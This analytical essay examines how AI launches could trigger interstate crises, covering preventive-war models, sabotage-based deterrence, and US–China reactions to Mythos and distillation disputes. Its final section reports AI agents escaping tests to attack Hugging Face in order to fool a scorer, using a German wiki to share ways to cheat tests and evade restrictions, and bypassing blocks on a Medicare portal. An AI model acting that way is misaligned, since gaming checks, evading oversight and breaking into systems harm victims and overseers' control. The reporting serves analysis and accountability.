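*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how an expected shift in power can lead a government to attack. A state that is weak now but growing stronger can try to avoid war by promising its rival a large share of whatever they are competing for. Once it is strong, however, it has good reason to break the promise. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rival can be certain that this will happen, so it fights while it still has a good chance of winning. This preventive motive can lead to war even when the two governments understand each other perfectly. Powell found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, including surprise attacks by states that gain from striking first.

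Suppose, for example, that two governments are competing for influence over a region, which is worth 1 a year to whoever has it. Both care slightly less about the future than the present, so next year's benefits count for 0.9 of this year's. Having that influence permanently is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

Now suppose that a firm in one of the countries announces a new AI capability, and the other government fears becoming weaker. That government has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today and would lose 1 in the fighting whether or not it won, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4. If the capability proves decisive, the government's chance of winning next year will fall to 0.2, and war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1. The stronger government will then have no reason to leave the weaker one with more than 1 in total, because the weaker one could not get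 more by fighting.

If the weakening government waits, it can get at most the whole prize for this year, worth 1, because it cannot trust promises about later years. If the shift is real, waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, much less than the 4 it could expect from war. If the announcement was empty and nothing changes, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6. If *p* is the probability that the shift is real, waiting is worth 4.6 − 2.7*p* on average, which is less than 4 when *p* is above about 22%.

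The threshold depends heavily on the cost of war. The table assumes a government can always give up the region rather than fight a war that would leave it worse off, so its later payoffs never fall below zero.

| | War costs 1 | War costs 3 | War costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of attacking now | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Value of waiting if the shift is real | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of waiting if it is not | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
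| Chance of a real shift above which it attacks | about 22% | about 44% | it never attacks |

If governments discount companies' claims, as some argue, an attack is less likely, but how much scepticism is enough to prevent one depends on what leaders think they would lose by fighting. Under the thresholds, a government that believes only one such claim in four would still attack if its expected loss from war were 1, but not if it were 3.

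This example makes war look much easier to start than it is. It assumes that the winner keeps the region forever, that attacking now would stop the shift, that leaders will learn within a year whether the capability is decisive, and that the stronger side will take everything it can. With war costing 1, the weakening side would attack even if it were sure that its chance of winning would otherwise fall only from 50% to just under 43%. Real states often decline by more than that without going to war, partly because they expect war to cost far more than it does here.

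Nuclear weapons greatly increase the harm an attacker can expect from a war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A reliable disarming strike would be extremely complicated and impossible to test, and the defender could respond with decoys or by moving its weapons unpredictably. If both sides believe this, attacking makes little sense, and the shift in power that might justify an attack is also less likely. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear forces will soon be useless may believe its survival is at stake, and would then accept a much more destructive war.

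A government would have to believe several things before reaching that conclusion. Patell and Guest consider a rival that fears the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way on everything indefinitely. The rival might doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States is close to having it, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can provide the advantage, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50% chance that Washington would then abuse it. The combined probability is 12.5%, well below the lowest threshold in the table. The rival might also expect to catch up later, which would give it another reason to wait.

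However, reassurance is also difficult because American intentions could change. The American government may not want to dominate anyone today, but a future president might, and the current one might want to after gaining great power. In a simple model, Patell and Guest show that a rival will hold back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the loss it would suffer from war divided by the loss it would suffer from being dominated. If those losses are 3 and 10, the limit is 30%. A rival that thought the chance was higher would attack, even if it fully trusted the current government.

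### What changes when a firm sets the pace

If the home government controlled the new technology, it could offer to slow down. In the example where war costs 1, a guaranteed delay of one year would remove the reason to attack at once. The weakening government could take its share this year and still fight next year with a 0.5 chance of winning, which is worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, today. Waiting would then be as good as war if the other side gave it only 0.4 of the region's value for this year.

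A government cannot offer a rival a delay if a company decides when to finish the model and has no obligation to wait. It might ask the firm to delay, but the firm would be thinking about its competitors and investors. One firm's agreement would not bind the others, and the rival might reasonably suspect that another American laboratory was only a few months behind. Even a firm that paused voluntarily could resume at any time, so the rival would have little reason to treat the pause as a promise.

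Companies also release new models every few months, so a rival government that decides to wait after one launch will soon have to reconsider, perhaps with little new information about how the company's home government intends to use the technology.

Private control can also make a rival less afraid. A firm might refuse to let the armed forces use its best model for certain purposes, or the armed forces might take years to learn how to use it. Either would make a technical lead less likely to become a military one. But this reassures a rival only if it believes that the firm and the government are really separate, and the Chinese reading of AlphaGo suggests that a rival may not believe this.

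### Sabotage and "mutual assured AI malfunction"

A government could try to stop a foreign AI project without starting a war by secretly sabotaging it, for example by hacking into a data centre and corrupting a training run. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was at the time head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

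"Superintelligence Strategy" described a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt. The paper argued that the leading AI powers were already in this situation.

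The most advanced American projects belong to companies, so a rival government's targets would be company data centres and perhaps company staff. A launch or a boastful announcement could be the evidence that persuades the rival to act. The firm might not know it had crossed a line, and its home government might not have known it was getting close.

Under the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates only after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under the newer doctrine, it has to act before the dangerous system exists, so it must rely on an estimate. That estimate might be based on a large order for chips, some job advertisements and an optimistic interview with a chief executive.

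Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a balance based on sabotage is stable only if governments can see one another's projects clearly and can disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while training a frontier model requires many thousands of advanced chips, but better methods could make projects smaller and easier to hide. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough to let foreign governments watch and interfere. Companies and their customers seem unlikely to accept leaving that access open to foreign governments. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such an arrangement as high. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development, so they have an alternative to promote.

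Sabotage could also escalate. If American investigators found that Chinese hackers had damaged an American firm's data centre, Washington would face an attack by a foreign state on American territory. The firm's project would by then have led to a crisis in which both governments felt threatened. If the investigators could not identify the attacker, the threat of retaliation would lose much of its force, a point Mueller makes about cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The attacker might then be tempted to try again.

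Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and his co-authors give one of the highest estimates of the chance of preventive conflict, and a group at RAND, an American research organisation, gives one of the lowest, in an article titled "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't". Patell and Guest also criticise a later piece in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that states cannot trust their rivals not to use extremely powerful AI against them. Patell and Guest think a government could earn some of that trust by accepting limits on how it would use such systems. But most of the measures they propose would bind the American government, and a rival alarmed by a company would want to know what limits applied to that company.

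## How have governments reacted when AI firms launched, announced or leaked?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Chinese officials worried that someone could use it to attack China's computer systems, and in September the minister of state security named it in a public warning. Launches by Chinese companies have also worried American officials, who threatened sanctions in response. On the public evidence, none of these events met the definition of an interstate crisis.

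### What Anthropic announced

The public first heard of Anthropic's Mythos model through a leak. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left draft documents in a data store that anyone could search. In one, the company said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic then confirmed that some customers were already testing the model. According to JBizNews' *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide Following Anthropic ‘Claude Mythos’ Data Leak*, the store held nearly 3,000 files, Anthropic blamed human error, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day.

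Anthropic officially announced Mythos on 7 April, saying in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from release and offered it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers did.

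Foreign experts could check some of these claims without using the model. Anthropic described three sets of flaws that programmers had already fixed. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and it let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. All three programs are open source, meaning anyone can read their code, so an engineer in Beijing could compare the old and new versions and see what had changed.

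For many of the flaws that still needed fixing, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. If Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the document existed in April. This gave Chinese analysts better evidence than an unsupported claim, but they still had to take Anthropic's word that the model had found nearly all the flaws without human help.

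Anthropic also connected the model to American power. It said it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It listed China among the states whose hackers threatened civilian and military systems. A Chinese official who already suspected that Anthropic worked closely with Washington could have cited these statements as support.

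### The first month

Friendly governments were the first to react publicly. iTnews' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic's Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* reports that officials in the United States, Canada and Britain met bankers to discuss Mythos because banks run old software that may contain many undiscovered flaws. In The News International's *Global banking crisis ahead?*, Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said the dangers of the conflict with Iran were familiar, while the threat from Mythos was unknown. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it a very serious challenge.

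Technology journalists and bloggers wrote the early Chinese commentary, much of it about business. *Claude Mythos*, a selection translated by ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, shows slightly grudging respect. Few of these writers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model, although some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI" because of the company's politics. The technology outlet GeekPark published a defense of the decision to withhold Mythos. The influencer account Cyber Zen Heart attributed the decision to genuine concern about safety but also to an attempt to justify a higher price.

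A writer at Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, joked that Anthropic could now collect "protection money" from companies afraid of hackers. He also worried that if other companies stopped selling their best models, weaker laboratories could no longer distil them or even find out how they solved problems. On this view, withholding a dangerous model may reassure a firm's own government while convincing foreign competitors that they will never catch up.

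According to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff at a meeting in Singapore in April and urged the company to give China access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. The request was unofficial, but governments often use such conversations to prepare for formal diplomacy. The approach alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council, and some in the administration took it as a sign that Beijing would try every possible way to get access to the model.

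Some American officials believed that Mythos and OpenAI's newest model had extended the American lead over China from about six months to between nine months and a year. Others were more cautious because China had caught up quickly before.

### May: talk of an emergency channel

Mythos also revived the idea of an emergency channel for AI between the American and Chinese governments. According to the Los Angeles Times, they first discussed one in 2023, when their leaders met in California. At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Americans wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control, but the Chinese delegation dismissed this as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue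 the talks but found it uninterested.

In May 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the channel. A senior American official publicly confirmed that the White House wanted a channel. The evidence of alarm in Beijing was weaker because it came from unnamed officials. Daniel Remler, an American who had taken part in the talks in Switzerland, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", but he was describing engineers rather than ministers.

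### June to September: fear of an American weapon

On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports his complaint that American organisations could use the model to look for flaws in Chinese systems while China could not even see it. Other countries were also shut out of Anthropic's best models at the time, because a temporary American order was keeping two newer ones from foreigners (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Zhou wanted China to build its own version as a deterrent. He was speaking for an industry that would profit from building it, so his remark is poor evidence of what the government thought.

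Better evidence came in early August from *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times and based on unnamed sources. The sources said officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The officials were drawing up possible responses, such as sanctions or adding American AI companies to a list of restricted firms.

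But Beijing intended to use these measures only if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. The same sources said that it was not preparing any immediate action against Anthropic or its competitors. The Chinese government wanted to keep relations fairly warm until Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, which was due on 24 September.

Sanctions would not have hurt Anthropic much, because it does not operate in China and stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in 2025.

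China's government commented directly in mid-September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of flaws and carry out complex attacks automatically, which posed "serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure". He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

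Chen's article covered six kinds of AI risk. The first, listed ahead of hacking, was the use of AI to spread political rumours and harmful information, which he said threatened China's political and ideological security. His ministry is responsible for finding such threats, so his warning does not prove that Xi was equally worried.

Chinese officials had also discussed with Alibaba and other Chinese firms how to limit the risks of their increasingly powerful models, according to the Bloomberg report. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed restricting access to future models according to how dangerous they were, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. The day after Chen's article, the internet regulator issued new guidance that listed loss of control over AI as a core risk.

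### DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials by publishing R1, a model that reasoned step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had claimed that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million. Investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many expensive chips, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

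Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but added that cheaper AI could be a good thing. The White House said the National Security Council was studying the implications. The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's products, and Australia and Taiwan banned them from government devices. These restrictions were mostly precautions against sending official data to China, and would have made sense even if R1 had been a mediocre model.

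Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, also said there was evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The following year, in April 2026, the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models but did not say that Beijing endorsed them, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 24 April the Chinese foreign ministry called American claims about stolen AI technology "utterly groundless", according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

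The dispute became more serious after Beijing-based Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July and claimed that it was among the best in the world on several tests. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions on developers who had stolen intellectual property.

China's Commerce Ministry replied that it would take all necessary measures to defend Chinese interests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said there was no evidence that Chinese firms had distilled American models, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese ones. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

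One of its arguments was that Chinese models had come out too soon after the leading American ones to be copies. This is weak, because a developer can start collecting a model's answers as soon as it has access, and can use them to train a model it is already building. But Kimi K3's quality does not prove theft, and American officials had not shown publicly how much of its ability came from distillation.

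In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) of distilling American models since at least late 2024, according to Boston 25 News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The agencies said the companies used several routes to get around restrictions and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among their developers.

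The agencies added that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a claim the April memo had not made. This did not mean that Beijing had ordered the firms' conduct, but American officials were now treating that conduct as partly a question about the Chinese state.

The Chinese government replied the next day. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry also rejected the accusations but said the two countries should cooperate more.

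### The Claude Code leak

In late March 2026, around the time of the Mythos leak, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. According to ChinaTalk's translation of a GeekPark article, the leak contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 500,000 lines of code. Kommersant's *Mythos развенчал банковскую защиту*, a Russian report on Mythos and the banks, dates the code leak to early April. This kind of code sets out which tools an AI model can use and how it should work through a task. It does not include the model's weights, so a rival could not use it to run Claude.

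GeekPark quoted Aaron Turner, a security researcher, as saying that the leak had shortened the time adversaries would need to copy an American strategic advantage. Kommersant, citing The Wall Street Journal, said that the leak had given hackers information they could use in attacks. It is unclear whether any government reacted.

Unauthorised access to Mythos might have caused more concern. In April Anthropic was investigating a claim that a small group had gained such access, according to iAfrica's *Banks Brace for Wave of AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. The group had reportedly used the model, but there was no sign that they meant harm. Unauthorised use is also less serious than copying a model's weights, because a company can close an account.

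### Did any of this amount to a crisis?

The table applies the three-part definition of an interstate crisis to the government that each event might have alarmed.

| Event | Government | Threat to basic values | Limited time | Fighting more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | United States | Partly: a shrinking technical lead | No sign | No sign |
| Claude Code leak, March 2026 | Unclear | No sign | No sign | No sign |
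| Mythos, April 2026 | China | Probably: danger to critical infrastructure | No sign | No sign |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | United States | Partly: a shrinking lead and suspected theft | No sign | No sign |

The case that the first condition was met is strongest for Mythos, because a minister said in print that such models endangered his country's infrastructure. It is weaker for the United States. On the day three American agencies accused Chinese firms of copying on an industrial scale, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese could "never get ahead of us". Officials who believe their lead is safe may be angry about theft without seeing a threat to the country's basic values.

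None of the governments seems to have faced a deadline. Anthropic had warned in April that other developers would soon have similar abilities, and in June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that AI could transform hacking within months. These warnings gave everyone a reason to repair software quickly, but they did not force China to decide by a particular date how to respond to the United States. Chen's article appeared five months after the announcement. By the time of the September advisory, the alleged distillation had been going on for almost two years.

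There is even less evidence that leaders expected fighting. Throughout these months the two governments observed a trade truce and prepared for meetings between their presidents. The measures they discussed were sanctions, lists of restricted companies and an emergency channel. Because neither government faced a deadline, these events do not qualify even as near crises.

This judgement could change if diaries and memoirs later show that Xi or Trump was more frightened than he appeared. By September, there had been no large wave of AI attacks to make the danger more immediate. Martin notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.

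### The launch or the rivalry?

Britain reacted to Mythos differently from China. As of late April, Anthropic had not given any British bank access to the model. Bailey took the danger seriously and asked for information, and the company agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on the flaws Mythos had found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. The Chinese visitor in Singapore had made a much bigger request, for the model itself. British officials worried mainly that criminals and other attackers would get hold of Mythos, while the model looked more dangerous to Chinese officials because it was also made in a rival country.

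Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon because it insisted on safeguards for military use of its models, and the US administration had banned federal agencies from using its technology. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes how Chinese commentators followed the dispute with some pleasure. But several of them concluded that the American state would assert more control over AI companies as the technology became more important. A rival state may therefore know that a firm acts independently and still expect the firm's government to take over its best model when it matters.

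Anthropic's lobbying had added to the distrust. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has long urged Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. After the company published a policy paper on 14 May calling for tougher measures, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily attacked it in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). On 12 September Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Asked about the essay two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering" and "confrontation", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). No comparable official statement seems to have followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April.

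The distrust extended beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in September. Liu feared that AI would take over his speciality within a year, but he kept working partly because he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced models.

But the rivalry cannot explain everything, because it was just as real in 2025, when the Trump administration showed little interest in talking to China about AI. Sullivan said in May 2026 that this had changed "in the past few weeks", after the announcement of Mythos. Trump's visit to Beijing probably helped, because officials preparing for a summit look for things to agree on, but Mythos gave them a concrete reason to discuss an emergency channel. In September the two governments agreed to create one for AI incidents.

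China has retaliated more readily against American government decisions than against AI firms' launches. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and other large Chinese firms to a list of companies that it says support China's military. China responded with export controls on two American rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. It took no similar step against Anthropic over Mythos.

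A launch could still bring Washington and Beijing into conflict indirectly. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Washington threatened sanctions and Beijing promised to retaliate if they were imposed. Had Washington imposed them, a release whose timing neither government chose would have led to an economic confrontation between them.

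## Who answers when a firm's AI agents break into systems abroad?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of this twelve weeks later, from an email. A launch or an announcement may worry a foreign government, but an intrusion into its computers gives it a definite injury to protest about. An intrusion can also look like the work of spies, who often break into foreign government systems.

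### Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, some of the company's agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The groups concluded that the agents mainly sought information about the test's automatic scorer so that they could fool it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

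The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's staff stopped it without knowing who was responsible, and co-founder Thomas Wolf told the BBC that the company at first had no idea where it came from (KBC's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models*). On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had hacked it. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly the next day.

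Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI told it who was behind the attack (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). OpenAI said that it had also informed law enforcement and other government authorities (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*). But for a week after the attack ended, even OpenAI could not have told the American government who was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials could truthfully have denied any knowledge of the attack, but they could not have helped the ministry.

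The attacker and the victim were both American, so no foreign government had grounds to protest. Chinese state-led accounts promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model", ChinaTalk reports, and many headlines celebrated Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to analyse the attack. The science ministry's newspaper noted that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It was easy for this coverage to treat the attack as a company's failure because the target was another American company.

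### The German wiki

In May and June, before targeting Hugging Face, OpenAI agents took over parts of DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board. They exchanged ways to cheat on their test tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*).

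OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks when Reuters published the story on 4 September. The researchers suspect that the company found out in June, when visitors from internet addresses linked to it appeared on the site, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such incidents. The European Commission received a report from the company and opened an inquiry (LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), citing Euronews).

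Whether this was a break-in is debatable, because visitors can edit a wiki. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called it a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. A government would find it harder to justify a diplomatic protest over unwanted edits to a public website than over an intrusion into a ministry.

China's Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, publicised the case in an article on WeChat. According to Global Times, the ministry described how the agents created backup pages when administrators began deleting their messages, and criticised the companies involved for not disclosing the activity promptly. The newspaper's account contains no accusation against the American government, although the ministry does make such accusations. In October 2025, for example, it accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the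 centre that keeps China's official time. But DseWiki was German, and the ministry was using the story to warn Chinese organisations about AI agents, so the lack of an accusation is only weak evidence of how it would react to an intrusion in China.

### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered the Australian portal was researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI test. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and got around the blocks there. It read some non-public statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

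Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which the Australian government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed the breach. According to the article, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Nobody read the email until the following afternoon.

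Agency staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact "low", took the portal offline and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email.

Meanwhile, the government was negotiating with OpenAI, a foreign company, over when to tell citizens about the breach of a government system. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. News reports on 18 September said that the company was disclosing six other incidents and would publish more within days. The agency's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about Medicare without mutual consent.

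Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and set up a taskforce to investigate. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion if OpenAI had not written. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

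Kwon said OpenAI staff had seen the intrusion as a technical matter, so they had written to technical staff instead of ministers (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He added that OpenAI now monitored training in real time and had recently reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

### Tencent and Amap

Chinese firms have had similar trouble. Swarmchasers, an AI safety research group, reported that AI agents repeatedly tried to extract information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October. The group linked the infrastructure the agents ran on to Tencent's cloud service. The agents sought details such as the usual entrances to parks and zoos. The Indian Express reports that most of the 2,818 recorded attempts failed, but some returned data, including visitor arrivals at Chengdu Zoo.

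Two days after the report appeared, Tencent acknowledged that it had been using the agents to evaluate other developers' models. It said it had not intended the agents' behaviour and had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. Alibaba declined to comment. Swarmchasers found no sign that the agents had got past Amap's main defences.

Outsiders exposed this case because the agents left traces on the open internet. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* argues that a more serious Chinese incident might stay hidden, because China requires firms to report such incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public. It suggests that foreigners would then have few ways to find out. An American hospital might have to discover a Chinese agent without help, and American officials would have to guess how much Beijing already knew.

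### Why Australia and the United States did not quarrel

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor" but insisted that the government took it seriously (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Albanese took his complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, which mentions no protest to Washington. The Australian government also wants American AI companies to invest in the country (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026), and a public row with the American government would not have helped attract that investment.

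The alliance also made the practical work easier. The Australian Signals Directorate could contact OpenAI's local team the day after it heard about the breach. Australian leaders had little reason to think that Washington was using an AI company to steal their health statistics, because the directorate works closely with American intelligence agencies and those agencies would have had little to gain from the theft.

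Suppose instead that the agent had entered a Chinese health ministry portal. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so Chinese officials would have no local team to call. An email from an American AI company describing a security flaw in a government server and offering a briefing might look like a trick. OpenAI's lawyers might also want to consult the US government before sending it. That would be understandable, but American officials would then know about the flaw before Chinese officials did.

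The delay would also look worse to Beijing. Australia accepted that OpenAI had taken four weeks to check the facts, although Albanese complained about it. Chinese investigators who found the intrusion during those weeks would see an American company keeping quiet about access to a government system. The claim that the agent had not read patients' records would be based on the company's own logs, and Beijing might doubt that they were complete.

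The earlier incidents would make an accident easier to believe, because OpenAI's agents are now known to sometimes break into systems where nobody sent them. They would also give an intelligence agency a convenient excuse for a real operation, so the state whose systems were breached might still doubt that it was an accident. Moscow had similar doubts about the Cuban exiles in 1963.

### When a firm's act becomes a state's

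A government that receives an innocent explanation may still demand that someone take responsibility. In law, attribution means treating an act as a state's own. The standard rules are in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept their main rules.

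Under Article 8, private conduct counts as a state's if the person or group acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. This is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because it had no proof that Washington had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A Pentagon contract with an AI firm would be much weaker evidence of control. *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility*, a summary by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, warns that states may therefore escape responsibility for harmful AI operations that they finance or benefit from.

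Article 4 covers the acts of a state's own organs, including its armed forces, so it applies when the government runs the agent itself. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that when a military cyber command deploys an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on which person or program carried out the action. The United States could therefore be responsible if a model escaped from a military exercise, but not if the same model escaped from a company's test.

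Article 11 allows private conduct to be attributed to a state that later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. The best-known example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants who stormed it were not acting for the Iranian state at first, but Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided to keep the hostages. The International Court of Justice held that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. If an American president merely praised a firm's accidental intrusion, that would probably not be enough for attribution. If the president also ordered the firm to maintain its access and pass the stolen files to the CIA, China would have a strong case for attributing the intrusion to the United States.

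A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. Governments disagree about when a cyber intrusion breaks such an obligation. Some say that unauthorised access violates sovereignty if it has certain effects. Britain says that international law has no specific rule of this kind for cyberspace.

### The duty to stop private harm

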